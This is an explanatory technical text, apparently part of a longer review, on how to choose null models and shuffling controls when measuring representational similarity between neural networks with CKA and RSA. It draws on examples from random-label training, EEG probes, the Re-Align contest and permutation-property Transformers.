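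The findings of Morcos and colleagues contradict the assumption for networks trained on fully random labels, at least under projection-weighted CCA. In their experiment, two random-label networks were no more alike than a random-label and a true-label network. Suppose this pattern is real and a perfectly accurate similarity score is applied to five networks of each kind. The score would always rate true-label networks as more similar to their own group, but would do so only about half the time for random-label networks. It would therefore pass only about 75% of the benchmark's comparisons, even though its ratings were accurate.

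For one graph architecture on the Flickr data, none of the 24 scores exceeded 0.40. For another on the small citation network, none exceeded 0.29, which is chance level. The groups clearly differed in accuracy in both cases, but accuracy alone cannot show whether all 24 scores missed a real difference or the last hidden layers did not differ in the way the test assumes.

A researcher would also be reasoning in a circle if they trusted CKA because it separates random-label networks from true-label ones, then used CKA to show that these networks have different representations. The second result would add no evidence, because the first test assumed the difference.

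### What else changes when labels are shuffled

A network trained on shuffled labels differs from a normal network in more than its knowledge of the task. According to *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019), the dominant view is that networks trained on natural data tend to learn an easier rule that fits the data rather than memorise everything. Shuffling the labels removes that rule, so the network has to learn differently. This can change several properties, each of which could explain a gap in similarity.

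| What can change | How it can affect the comparison |
|---|---|
| Training time | Memorising usually takes more updates, so the groups cannot match in both training time and fit |
| Size of weights and activations | Scores that depend on scale change even if the pattern of responses stays the same |
| Effective dimension | The chance level of ordinary CKA rises or falls with the participation ratio |
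| Class structure | True-label networks group new images by class, which random-label networks have no reason to do |
| Generalisation | True-label networks are accurate on new images, while random-label networks are at chance |

Networks trained on the same labels can have different representations because of their training settings. Morcos and colleagues trained 200 networks of the same design on the true labels with different learning rates (the size of the steps by which training adjusts the weights). The networks reached similar training loss, but their representations fell into five clusters that corresponded to the learning rates. If random-label networks need a different learning rate or a longer schedule to fit their labels, that alone could make their representations look different from those of true-label networks.

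*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) illustrates how hard it is to match the two groups. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through scalp electrodes. Zare adapted a pretrained EEG model called REVE to diagnoses of Western patients, using either correct or scrambled labels, and evaluated it on Korean patients. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. On a task with two diagnoses, the average AUROC was 0.8397 with correct labels and 0.8392 with scrambled ones.

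Zare does not treat the comparison as a test of whether correct labels made a difference, because the runs also differed in length and random seed. The correct-label runs could train for up to 20 passes through the data, and the scrambled-label runs for only 10. The difference in training could have hidden a real effect of the labels.

Differences in effective dimension can also distort the comparison. Suppose that with 1,001 inputs, true-label networks have a participation ratio of 9 and random-label networks have one of 90. The chance level of ordinary CKA is then 0.009 for the true-label networks and 0.09 for the random-label networks, which gives the random-label networks an advantage. Swapping the ratios would reverse the advantage. Debiased CKA removes this problem because its chance level is zero in both groups.

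The method of randomising labels can introduce further differences. In the ReSi language tests, Klabunde and colleagues replaced the labels with random choices from five new ones, although the film-review task has only two classes. The groups therefore differed in the number of classes as well as in whether the labels were correct. In the graph tests, a randomised label was never the true one, so it still carried a little information by ruling out one class. A true shuffle avoids both problems because it keeps every label and its frequency.

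Class structure and generalisation are a large part of what it means to learn the task, so removing them makes no sense if the claim is that learning the task makes networks similar. They are rival explanations only if the claim is more specific. Morcos and colleagues found that similarity can follow accuracy even when every network is trained on correct labels. Across pairs of networks of different widths, test accuracy and CCA distance had a correlation of −0.96, so more accurate networks were also more similar. Width changed along with accuracy, so this correlation does not show that accuracy caused the similarity.

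### Which claims the control can support

Random-label networks are a good control for the claim that two networks are similar because they learned the real task. They have the same architecture and training images as the true-label networks, and they are also fully trained. If their later layers are much less alike than those of true-label networks, training on these images is not enough to produce the similarity, and correct labels must have contributed. Neither a pairing shuffle nor an untrained network can establish this.

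Networks trained on shuffled labels are much too weak a control for the claim that two models share a particular mechanism. Suppose one model recognises dogs by the shape of their snouts and another by the texture of their fur. Both are accurate, so both place new photographs of dogs close together and away from photographs of cars. If their last hidden layers represented only the class, their CKA would be 1. Training on shuffled labels doesn't teach a network to group dogs together, so the two accurate models would easily score higher than two shuffled-label networks, even though they use different mechanisms.

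A result supports a claim only to the extent that it would be less likely if the claim were false. Suppose pairs of competent models beat the random-label baseline 99% of the time when they share a mechanism and 98% of the time when they do not. Beating the baseline would raise the odds of a shared mechanism by only about 1%. Testing more networks or shuffles would not help, because the baseline networks lack both competence and the mechanism, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

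Testing for a mechanism requires a control model that is just as accurate but does not use the mechanism. Another ReSi test comes closer to this. Klabunde and colleagues added shortcuts to the training data, such as a coloured dot that reveals a photograph's class or a special symbol that reveals a sentence's label. They then compared networks trained with shortcuts of differing reliability. CKA separated these groups perfectly for GraphSAGE and ResNet-18, but for BERT it reached only 0.38, not far above the chance level of 0.29. On the same film-review data, it reached 0.59 for random labels. A score that detects whether BERT learned real labels may therefore reveal little about which cues BERT uses. This control is still imperfect, because networks that rely on a shortcut lose accuracy once it becomes unreliable.

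A random-label control can be enough to support the more modest claim about learning the task, if the experiment is careful. The networks trained on real labels and those trained on shuffled labels need the same architecture, images and optimiser. Since the two groups cannot match in both training time and fit, researchers should compare them once after the same number of updates and once at the same training loss. If the gap appears both times, training time is an unlikely explanation. Researchers should also use true shuffles, measure similarity on held-out inputs and choose a score whose chance level does not depend on effective dimension.

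The experiment should include several shuffles, with several networks trained on each, so that the result does not depend on one unusual set of labels. The strength of the evidence depends on the number of networks rather than the number of images. The same limit applies when researchers permute task names across a set of trained models.

Researchers could make the result much easier to interpret by training another group of networks on the same images with different but meaningful labels, such as whether a photograph was taken indoors or outdoors. If these networks are as similar to the true-label networks as the true-label networks are to each other, learning any real task may be enough to produce the similarity. If they are clearly less similar, the particular task matters. Even then, the true-label networks might share only broad categories, which researchers could test by shuffling labels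 only within each category.

### Shuffling a probe's labels

Shuffling a probe's labels takes much less computation than training a network on shuffled labels, because the researcher refits only the probe. Zare used this control on a probe of REVE's representations of EEG recordings from 23 children with epilepsy. The probe had to distinguish four-second segments recorded during a seizure from other segments of the same recordings, and Zare always tested it on a child whose data it had not been fitted to. It reached an AUROC of 0.793. Zare then shuffled the labels within each child's data and refitted the entire probe, repeating this 100 times. The shuffled scores averaged 0.502, with a standard deviation of 0.010, and none reached 0.793. The p-value is therefore 1/101, or about 0.0099, the lowest that 100 shuffles can give.

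The average of 0.502 is expected, since any probe should score about 0.5 on new children when the labels are random. The spread is more informative, because it shows that 0.793 is about 29 standard deviations above the average. The true spread may be somewhat larger, because a seizure can last for many segments in a row and a full shuffle breaks up these runs, so the segments are not strictly exchangeable. This is unlikely to change the conclusion that REVE's representation contains information about seizures, because the gap is so large.

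The test does not show that REVE learned this information during pretraining. Zare also tried versions of REVE with random weights, and the probe still reached 0.691, so only the difference between 0.691 and 0.793 can count as evidence for pretraining. The difference was even smaller for another model, BIOT. Its probe distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people with an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.835 for an untrained BIOT, even though the shuffled average was 0.503 and the p-value was again 0.0099.

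The test also doesn't show that REVE is better than simpler methods. A classifier using hand-designed EEG features reached 0.739 on the seizure task. The 95% confidence interval for REVE's advantage ran from −0.4 to 11.2 percentage points, so the advantage might be zero.

A significant result also doesn't show what information the probe uses. Zare found that a probe could tell perfectly which of two datasets a recording came from, while shuffled labels gave averages between 0.488 and 0.506. If one dataset contained mostly patients and the other mostly healthy people, a probe for the disease could succeed by detecting the dataset and would still pass the same shuffling test.

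What gets shuffled also matters. For diagnoses, Zare shuffled the labels between people rather than between segments, because all of a person's segments share one diagnosis. In a comparison of 59 people with Alzheimer's disease or frontotemporal dementia, the probe scored 0.670 with REVE's representations. The shuffled scores averaged 0.517, and the p-value was 0.099. Their standard deviation was 0.106, about ten times that in the seizure task. Shuffling thousands of individual segments would have made the spread look far smaller, even though the study included only 59 people.

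Ordinary shuffling also does not reveal when a powerful probe does well because it can memorise, which may happen even if the representation does not make the property easy to read. With shuffled labels, such a probe still scores at chance on held-out data. Hewitt and Liang addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), using probes for grammatical properties of words, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. They gave each word a random label and kept that label every time the word appeared, so "dog" might always get label 17. Since the same words return in the test sentences, a probe that can memorise words will do well on this control task.

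Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Suppose one probe scores 97% on the real task and 92% on the control task, a selectivity of 5 points, and another scores 95% and 70%, a selectivity of 25 points. The second probe is slightly less accurate on the real task, but its accuracy there is better evidence about the representation because it is less able to succeed by memorising words.

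## Similarity that comes from shared categories or shared timing

Two image classifiers can pass a full pairing shuffle just because both separate dogs from cars, even if two dog photographs that are almost identical in one network's representation are far apart in the other's. Passing therefore doesn't show that the networks represent individual photographs in the same way.

### A worked example

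Suppose that the centred Gram matrices of two networks are C + E and C + F. Each entry of C depends only on the categories of the two photographs, and C is the same in both networks. E and F contain everything specific to individual photographs, and they are unrelated to C and to each other. If C carries 80% of the squared norm of each matrix, then

CKA = ⟨C + E, C + F⟩ / (‖C + E‖ · ‖C + F‖) ≈ ‖C‖² / (‖C‖² / 0.8) = 0.8

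The products that involve E or F nearly cancel out, which leaves only C in the numerator. The example uses the matrices from debiased CKA, which have zeros on the diagonal, to exclude the chance level of ordinary CKA. The networks then have a debiased CKA of about 0.8, even though they share no structure at the level of individual photographs.

With 1,000 photographs, a full shuffle gives scores around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.0014, so the real score is more than 500 standard deviations above chance. A restricted shuffle swaps dogs only with dogs and cars only with cars, so it leaves C unchanged and scrambles only F, which already had nothing in common with E. The shuffled scores therefore stay around 0.8, the real score lies among them, and the test usually does not reject the null hypothesis.

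The four-input example from earlier shows the same contrast. Suppose the first two inputs are dogs, the last two are cars, and both networks respond with x = (1, 1, −1, −1). The p-value under a full shuffle was 1/3. The restricted shuffle swaps inputs only within a category, which allows four orderings. All four leave x unchanged, so the p-value is 1.

Categories can make up 80% of the squared norm while explaining much less than 80% of the variance, because CKA squares the variance of each direction, so a few strong directions outweigh many weak ones. Suppose ten equally common categories account for 30% of a layer's variance, spread evenly over nine directions, and individual differences account for the other 70%, spread evenly over 200. The categories contribute 0.3²/9 = 0.0100 to the squared norm and the individual differences contribute 0.7²/200 = 0.0025, so the categories make up 80%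 of the total.

### Dogs aren't cars

A contest at Re-Align (2026), a workshop on representational alignment at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gave researchers a reason to exploit this property of CKA. One task was to find the 20 vision models in a fixed pool with the highest average CKA, and the other was to find 1,000 images on which the models in the pool would differ as much as possible. *Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) presents the winning entries for both tasks. It argues that CKA mixes agreement on categories with agreement on individual inputs, and that agreement on categories dominates whenever the images span many categories.

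The Re-Align paper *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes an entry for the image task. The entry starts by splitting each table of activations into X = M + W, where M gives every image the average activations of its category and W holds each image's difference from that average. If all images belong to one category, every row of M is the same, so centring removes M and the score depends only on W.

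The winning team therefore chose only from photographs of dogs and their relatives. It took 6,250 photographs from ImageNet, covering 118 dog breeds and 7 kinds of wild canid, and recorded the activations of 25 models on them. It then searched for the 1,000 photographs that gave these models the lowest average CKA. On the full pool of about 141 models, the selection had an average CKA of 0.446, compared with 0.607 for the entry in 72nd place.

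The team concludes that restricting the images reveals real differences between architectures. Based on earlier research, it suggests that convolutional networks (CNNs), which build up an image from small patches, group dogs by texture and background. It expects vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image from the first layer, to group them by pose and outline. The contest did not test this explanation.

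The team searched for dog photographs that the models disagreed about, so some of the drop in CKA would have occurred with any kind of image. The result therefore doesn't show how much of the drop came from using only dogs. The runner-up's entry had an average CKA of 0.450, almost the same as the team's. A fair test would compare random dog photographs with random photographs from all categories, and then run the same search on both collections.

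*Dogs aren't Cars* also goes too far in claiming that dog photographs remove the categorical signal "entirely". Each breed is a separate ImageNet class, and a network trained on ImageNet has learned to tell breeds apart. M would be constant only if all the photographs showed one class, so agreement on breeds can still raise the score. The remaining 0.446 may also include some chance similarity if the contest used ordinary CKA, as the team did in its own calculations.

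For the model task, Re-Align's *Maximizing Alignment via the Densest k-Subgraph* reports that the team expected vision transformers to align most closely, because earlier research had found that architecture largely determines similarity. The team computed CKA between the models on two sets of images and let a search program choose any 20 models. The program chose mostly small convolutional networks.

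| Set of 20 models | First image set | Second image set | Contest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly small CNNs | 0.675 | 0.649 | 0.759 |
| Larger CNNs related to ResNet | 0.697 | 0.631 | 0.736 |
| Vision transformers only | 0.493 | 0.392 | not entered |

*Dogs aren't Cars* calls its explanation "capacity-forced convergence". On this account, small models lack the capacity for distinctive representations, so they rely on the category information that any competent classifier needs. If so, the highest CKA scores in the pool reflect shared competence at the task more than shared ways of representing individual images.

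The contest is weak evidence for this explanation because capacity and architecture changed together. The winning set also includes VGG11, an older network with more than 130 million parameters, so not every model in it has low capacity. Re-Align's *Architecture-Homogeneous Model Selection for Representational Alignment*, a report on a rival entry, credits shared architecture instead. That entry's best set, mainly convolutional networks that blur their intermediate results, scored 0.729.

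Earlier evidence also points against capacity-forced convergence, the idea that limited capacity pushes networks toward similar representations. Ciernik and colleagues (2025) note in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* that networks differing only in their random starting weights become more similar as they get wider. A better test would vary the size of one architecture and measure agreement separately between and within categories. Capacity-forced convergence predicts that the smallest networks would agree more between categories, but it gives no reason to expect better agreement within them.

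Similarity scores depend on the choice of images, even when the images aren't chosen to lower the scores. Ciernik and colleagues computed CKA between 64 vision models on 23 image collections, then checked whether the pairs that were most similar on one collection were also most similar on another. Similarity varied little across collections for pairs whose average was very high or very low, and more for pairs in the middle. The ranking carried over best among self-supervised models, which learn without category labels, and less well among models trained to classify images. This would make sense if part of the similarity between classifiers depends on which categories the test images contain, but it doesn't establish that.

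### Agreement within categories

In the worked example, the networks agree only on categories. Real networks can agree on more, and Koepke and colleagues measured how much more for vision and language models on ImageNet. They measured agreement within classes by computing RSA separately in each of the 1,000 classes, and agreement between classes by averaging the photographs in each class and comparing the averages.

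Within classes, the agreement between vision and language models was 77% to 85% of the agreement between different vision models. Between classes, the RSA between vision and language models was 0.79, about 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. The detailed captions given to the language models evidently carried enough information to reproduce much of the vision models' ordering within a class. A shared response to categories cannot explain the within-class agreement, because all the photographs in each comparison belong to the same class.

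These figures do not fit easily with Koepke and colleagues' conclusion that the models agree on broad structure and differ mainly in fine structure within categories. Relative to vision models, the agreement is about as good within classes as between them. It is lowest, at 51% to 58%, for RSA over all photographs. Only about 0.1% of pairs of photographs come from the same class, so most of that shortfall must come from pairs in different classes. The models may roughly agree on how similar dogs are to wolves and on which dogs resemble each other, but disagree on which dogs resemble which wolves.

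The same issue arises in comparisons between networks and brains. According to *Inferring DNN-brain alignment using representational similarity analyses can be problematic*, researchers often call a network with a high RSA score a good model of biological vision, even though such networks fail to account for most vision experiments in psychology. The paper shows that two systems that both classify objects can easily get a high score. Measuring agreement within categories would remove this source of similarity, but the systems could still agree because of something else in the photographs, such as their backgrounds.

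### A significant score without matching inputs

Timing can mislead in the same way. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, studied agents that learn to play ProcGen, a collection of video games with program-generated levels. Each agent trained on 200 levels and then played levels it had never seen. Keshari recorded 1,024 game screens from the training levels and 1,024 from the new levels, then computed CKA between the agent's activations on the two sets, intending to measure how specific the agent's representation was to its training levels.

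The score was 13 to 86 standard deviations above the average of the shuffled scores, depending on the game and network design. But CKA is meaningful only if matching rows come from the same input. Here they came from different screens in different levels, so the pairing was invalid and the high score is not evidence that the representations were similar.

The rows did have something in common, because Keshari had recorded both sets in the same order of time steps. To test whether this shared order produced the score, Keshari separately varied the source of the second set of screens (new levels or other training levels) and the order of its rows (in step with the first set or shuffled). The table gives the average over three training runs, with 512 screens in each set. IMPALA and FPN are two designs for the part of the agent that processes the screen.

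| Game and design | New levels, in step | New levels, shuffled | Training levels, in step | Training levels, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot, IMPALA | 0.008 | 0.003 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Starpilot, FPN | 0.014 | 0.003 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Fruitbot, IMPALA | 0.259 | 0.040 | 0.251 | 0.039 |
| Fruitbot, FPN | 0.081 | 0.015 | 0.097 | 0.014 |

Replacing the new levels with training levels hardly changed the score in Fruitbot, and in Starpilot it raised the score for one design and lowered it slightly for the other. The change should have been consistent if the score measured how the agent represents new levels compared with familiar ones. Shuffling the rows reduced the Fruitbot scores by a factor of 5.6 to 7.0 in both designs. The score therefore depended on the alignment of time steps, not on the difference between the levels. Screens from early in a level presumably resemble other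 early screens more than late ones, which would be enough to line up the two tables.

In a third game, Heist, changing only how the collected screens were arranged changed the score by a factor of 4.6 for IMPALA and 6.3 for FPN. Raw scores also exaggerated the difference between the two designs in Fruitbot. IMPALA's raw score was 3.44 times as high as FPN's, but only 1.14 times as high after Keshari divided each score by its chance level. In one of the three runs, FPN scored higher.

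The small p-values were calculated correctly. The pairing shuffle tests whether the order of the rows matters, and it did because rows in the same position came from the same time step. A restricted shuffle that swapped only screens from the same time step would have preserved this alignment and given a much more suitable null distribution. But it would not have fixed the original comparison, because the two sets contained different screens and so had no correct pairing for a shuffle to break.

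### Which inputs can trade places

To choose a shuffle that respects exchangeability, researchers first list what two networks would still share under the null hypothesis, such as categories, time steps or repeated views of the same object. They then allow only swaps that preserve this shared structure.

Groups of related inputs show why this is necessary. Suppose two networks process the same 50 video clips of 20 frames each. Each network gives all frames of a clip the same activations, but the similarities between clips in one network are unrelated to those in the other. Each network spreads the clips evenly over 50 directions, scaled so that two frames from the same clip have an inner product of about 1.

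A Gram matrix of these 1,000 frames has 19,000 off-diagonal entries for pairs of frames from the same clip, which contribute about 19,000 to its squared norm. The 980,000 entries for pairs from different clips have mean zero and variance 1/50, so they contribute about 19,600. Only the same-clip entries match between the two networks, so the debiased CKA is 19,000/38,600, or about 0.5.

A full shuffle scatters the frames of each clip, and the shuffled scores have a standard deviation of only 0.0014 around zero. The test would therefore count the networks as strongly related, although all they share is that frames from the same clip look alike. Shuffling whole clips keeps their frames together, so the shuffled scores stay around 0.5, and the test correctly finds no evidence that the networks agree on how the clips relate to each other.

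*Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) sets out this approach for brain imaging, where several measurements may come from one person and several people from one family. The researcher divides the observations into blocks, then shuffles either the observations within each block or the blocks as wholes. The researcher can swap whole blocks only if they have the same size and the same internal pattern of dependence, so a clip of 20 frames cannot be swapped with a clip of 12. The researcher needs to know which observations depend on each other, but not how strongly.

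Blocks can also contain smaller blocks. If several people each took part in several scanning sessions, the measurements within one session may be exchangeable even though measurements from different sessions are not. The different kinds of shuffle test different claims about two networks:

| Shuffle | What stays matched | What a small p-value supports |
|---|---|---|
| Any input with any other | Nothing | The networks are related in some way, possibly only through groups or timing |
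| Inputs within each group | The groups | The networks agree on something finer than the groups |
| Whole groups, with the order inside each kept | Which inputs belong together, and their order | The networks agree on how the groups relate to each other |

The choice of shuffle depends on the claim as well as on the data. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* likewise states that both the hypothesis and the study design determine how to form the blocks. Shuffling photographs within categories such as dogs and cars is the right way to test whether two networks agree on individual photographs, while moving whole categories tests whether they agree that dogs are more like wolves than like cars.

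### What restricted shuffles cost

Restrictions reduce the number of possible orderings. A single group of n inputs has n! orderings, and with several groups the total is the product of the factorials of their sizes. Ten categories of 100 photographs still leave far more orderings than anyone could use. But if there are four pairs of inputs and swaps are allowed only within a pair, there are 2⁴ = 16 orderings, so the p-value cannot fall below 1/16, or about 0.06. With one photograph per category, no swap is possible and the p-value is always 1. Winkler and colleagues also warn that restrictions can reduce a test's power.

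A more serious problem is that a restricted shuffle can preserve the similarity that the researcher wants to test. Suppose that broad categories such as dogs and cars carry 50% of the squared norm of each Gram matrix, that finer categories such as dog breeds and makes of car carry another 30%, and that the remaining 20% is specific to individual photographs. Two networks agree on the broad and the fine categories but not on the individual photographs, so their debiased CKA is about 0.8. The result of the test depends on which photographs can trade places:

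| Photographs trade places | Average shuffled score | Result for a real score of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Freely | 0 | The networks are related |
| Within dogs and within cars | 0.5 | The networks agree on more than broad categories |
| Within a breed or make of car | 0.8 | No evidence of agreement on individual photographs |

Shuffling within broad categories is the right way to test whether both networks distinguish breeds. Shuffling within breeds would keep all of the relevant agreement in every shuffled score, so the test would find nothing even if they did. A large p-value from a restricted shuffle may therefore mean only that the shuffle preserved whatever the networks have in common.

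The shuffled average still needs to be reported with debiased CKA, because it is zero only when the shuffle covers all orderings. In the example, shuffling within broad categories gives an average of 0.5. Subtracting this from the score of 0.8 leaves 0.3, the share of the squared norm on which the networks agree beyond the broad categories. A calibrated score that takes its threshold from the same restricted shuffle would be about (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6, because the threshold is only slightly above the average when there are many photographs.

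Researchers can also remove the category part before they compute a score, by subtracting each category's average activations and keeping only W. Debiased CKA would then be near 0 in the first example of this section, which is easier to interpret than a score of 0.8 with a large p-value. Shuffling within categories can still provide the p-value. Both methods need category labels, and researchers have to decide how fine those labels should be. For instance, they would have to choose categories for the 1,024 Wikipedia images used to compare vision and language models before applying either method.

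## Permuting task names across a set of trained models

Researchers test the claim that related tasks produce similar networks by shuffling the task names across a set of trained networks. This claim is about many networks, whereas shuffling inputs tests whether two particular networks are related. Shuffling task names leaves the networks unchanged, so it requires no retraining, unlike a random-label control.

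### Sixteen properties of ordered lists

Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on small Transformers in *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*. Each input was a list of the numbers 1 to n in some order, with n between 2 and 30, and each network learned to compute one property of such lists. An example of a property is the number of descents, which are places where a number is followed by a smaller one. The list [4, 1, 5, 2, 3] has two descents.

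The 16 properties form eight pairs with an exact mathematical relation. Descents are paired with recoils, which are the descents of the inverse list. The inverse lists the position of each number in the original. In [4, 1, 5, 2, 3], the 1 is second, the 2 fourth, the 3 fifth, the 4 first and the 5 third, so the inverse is [2, 4, 5, 1, 3]. This inverse has one descent, so the original list has one recoil.

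Meng and colleagues trained three networks per property, 48 in total, each from a different seed (the number that determines the random choices in training). The test then went as follows:

1. Run the same 4,096 lists through all the networks and record their final-layer activations.
2. For each pair of properties, compute linear CKA between networks with different seeds. Three networks on each side give six such combinations, and their average is the score of the pair.
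3. Put the scores in a table with 16 rows and 16 columns. Of the 120 pairs of different properties, eight are related. Subtract the average score of the other 112 from the average of these eight.
4. Shuffle the 16 names, using the same new order for rows and columns, and recompute the difference. Repeat this 100,000 times.

The average CKA was 0.1375 for the related pairs and 0.0903 for the others. The one-sided p-value was 0.015, so about 1,500 of the shuffles gave a difference at least as large as the real one.

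### Why the names move with whole models

Scores that share a network are not independent. If we shuffled the 120 scores directly and picked any eight as "related", we would ignore this dependence. *Strength of Social Tie Predicts Cooperative Investment in a Human Social Network* explains that data on pairs of people have the same problem, because if one person is an outlier, every entry in that person's row and column will be too.

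Suppose a researcher had declared eight pairs of properties related, all including descents. Suppose also that the descents networks happened to have the same high score with all 15 other properties, and that every other pair scored lower. Shuffling the names assigns "descents" to these networks one time in 16, so the p-value is about 0.06. Shuffling the scores individually would give a p-value of about 1 in 130 million, because it would treat the eight high scores as separate coincidences even though they all involve the descents networks.

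In the real experiment, each property belongs to exactly one related pair, so the danger is instead that shuffling scores could miss a real effect. If every score were the sum of one contribution from each of its two properties, all ways of dividing the properties into eight pairs would have the same total. Shuffling names therefore ignores these contributions, while shuffling scores would count them as chance variation.

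Neuroscientists use the same method. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compares all 28 pairs of eight people and shuffles their names. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies the method to tables of similarities between neurons and rejects shuffling individual entries as an "implausibly easy null".

### What related tasks also have in common

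Shuffling task names requires the tasks to be exchangeable. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) examines the version of this test that biologists use to compare tables of distances. Its simulations show that the test's false-positive rate can differ from the intended rate when the data have internal structure, such as similar measurements from nearby places.

Tasks can have such structure too. Meng and colleagues sort their properties into families, such as those about local order and those about positions, and all eight related pairs lie within a family. If networks from the same family are more alike for any reason, the related pairs will have higher scores. Shuffling names only within families would test whether the related pairs also score higher than other pairs from their own family. The 16 properties form one family of four and two of six, which leaves 3 × 15 × 15 = 675 ways to form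 the pairs, so the p-value could be as low as 0.0015.

Related tasks may also be equally difficult. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained small Transformers on geometric questions about cities. Networks trained only to decide whether two line segments cross failed to learn the task, and their CKA with networks trained on the other tasks was near zero.

Suppose, for example, that networks can learn only eight of 16 tasks, and that these eight make up four of the related pairs. Suppose also that CKA is 0.5 between any two networks that have learned their tasks and 0 otherwise. The average CKA is then 0.25 for related pairs and 0.11 for the rest, and shuffling the names gives a p-value of about 0.005. The test would be significant even though the mathematical relation did nothing except make the tasks in each pair equally hard.

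The answers are another possible explanation. Over all lists of a given length, two related properties have the same distribution of answers, apart from a shift by one in one of the eight pairs. A random list of 30 numbers has on average 14.5 descents, 14.5 recoils and one fixed point (a number standing in its own position). The average number of descents grows with the length of the list, while the average number of fixed points stays at one. Tracking length therefore helps a network count descents or recoils, and this alone could raise the CKA between networks trained on those two tasks. Meng and colleagues adjusted for length when they fitted probes, but their formula for CKA includes no such adjustment. Computing CKA separately for each length would remove this explanation.

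The set of 16 properties contains a useful control. By a classical theorem, descents have the same distribution as excedances (numbers larger than their position). Recoils and deficiencies (numbers smaller than their position) also share this distribution. Four pairs, such as descents and excedances, therefore have matching answer distributions but are not among the eight related pairs. If these four pairs scored as high as the related pairs, the distribution of answers alone might explain the result.

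Some of the difference could also come from the chance level of ordinary CKA. The networks are 256 units wide, so their participation ratio is at most 256 and their chance level at most 256/4,095, or about 0.06. Related tasks may produce similar participation ratios, and pairing high ratios with high ones raises the average chance level. Debiased CKA would avoid this.

### Transforming the inputs

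The result of Meng and colleagues' second test is much harder to explain away. They kept the first network's input unchanged and gave the second network either the same list, that list after the correct transformation, or that list after a wrong one. The two transformations were the inverse and the complement, which replaces each number k with n + 1 − k.

For descents and recoils, the inverse is correct. The list [4, 1, 5, 2, 3] has two descents.

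| Input to the recoils network | List | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same list | [4, 1, 5, 2, 3] | 1 |
| Inverse | [2, 4, 5, 1, 3] | 2 |
| Complement | [2, 5, 1, 4, 3] | 3 |

The correct transformation gave a higher CKA than both alternatives in all eight relations. If it made no difference, a higher or lower CKA would be equally likely in each relation, and the chance of all eight differences having the same sign would be 2/2⁸, or about 0.0078, the lowest p-value possible with eight relations. Meng and colleagues averaged over seeds before counting, and no property belongs to two relations, so the test does not count the same network twice.

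Because the same networks appear in all three conditions and both transformations preserve the length of the list, differences in difficulty, training or response to length cannot explain the result. However, the correct transformation also makes the right answers match on every row, apart from a constant shift in one pair, which centring removes. Two networks that represent their answers in the final layer would then have a higher CKA even if they calculated those answers in completely different ways. To look for agreement beyond the answer, a researcher could subtract the average activations for each combination of length and answer, then check whether the correct transformation still raises CKA.

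In a third, less successful experiment, Meng and colleagues trained each network on four properties and varied how many related pairs linked the two networks' training sets. The average CKA was 0.29 with no related pairs, 0.28 with one, 0.27 with two and 0.36 with four. Going from none to four raised CKA in only seven of 12 comparisons (p = 0.77). The average increase was 0.07 with a standard deviation of 0.21, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It gives no sign that the effect carries over to networks with several tasks, but it does not refute the first result.

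### Inputs, training runs and tasks

The 4,096 lists make each CKA value precise for a given pair of checkpoints. They don't measure how much the value would change if the networks were retrained, and this variation can be large.

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracies ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%, but in the last layer, any two networks' tables of distances between photographs shared on average only 44% of their variance. Networks trained on entirely separate photographs of the same categories differed by about as much. A researcher who trained one network on each set of photographs could therefore mistake an effect of the starting weights for an effect of the data.

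Variation between seeds also determines what counts as a high score. Park found that CKA between networks trained on the same single task could vary substantially from seed to seed, and that CKA between networks trained on different single tasks was as low as 0.48. When each network learned two tasks, average CKA was always above 0.84 between different combinations of tasks and at least 0.89 between seeds of the same combination. Although 0.84 is well below 1, it is close to what retraining on identical tasks can give.

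Because each network takes part in many pairs, the number of pairs exaggerates the amount of evidence. Suppose each score is an overall average plus a contribution from each of the two networks, with standard deviation a, plus a remainder specific to the pair, with standard deviation e. The average over all pairs of n networks then has the variance

4a²/n + 2e²/(n(n − 1))

With ten networks and a = e = 0.05, the standard error is 0.032. Treating the 45 pairs as independent would give 0.013, which is far too small.

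Recent studies of language models apply the same principle. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) counts each training run as one unit and treats checkpoints from the same run as repeated measurements. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) draws on a collection of 25 pretrained models, each fine-tuned five times, but uses only one fine-tuned version of each because versions with the same pretraining are not independent.

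What researchers need to repeat depends on the claim:

| Claim | What needs repeating | Number in Meng and colleagues' experiment |
|---|---|---|
| These two checkpoints respond to lists in related ways | Inputs | 4,096 lists |
| Training on descents and training on recoils tend to give similar networks | Training runs | 3 per property |
| Related properties tend to give more similar networks than unrelated ones | Properties | 16, in eight related pairs |

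### Generalising to new inputs and new networks

Many claims are meant to hold for both new inputs and new networks, just as a neuroscience result may be meant to hold for both new images and new people. Schütt and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, address the neuroscience case with a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the collected data with replacement.

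The obvious approach is to resample people and images together, but Schütt and colleagues show that this counts measurement noise three times. Resampling only people gives a variance V_P that includes the noise once, and resampling only images gives V_I, which also includes it once. Resampling both gives V_PI, which includes it three times. With many people and images, the combination

2(V_P + V_I) − V_PI

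therefore includes every source of variation exactly once. If people contribute a variance of 4, images 9 and noise 2, the three bootstraps give 6, 11 and 19. The formula gives 2 · 17 − 19 = 15, which is the correct total. Resampling can also draw the same image twice, and Schütt and colleagues leave out the comparison of such an image with itself, because every model would predict its distance of zero correctly.

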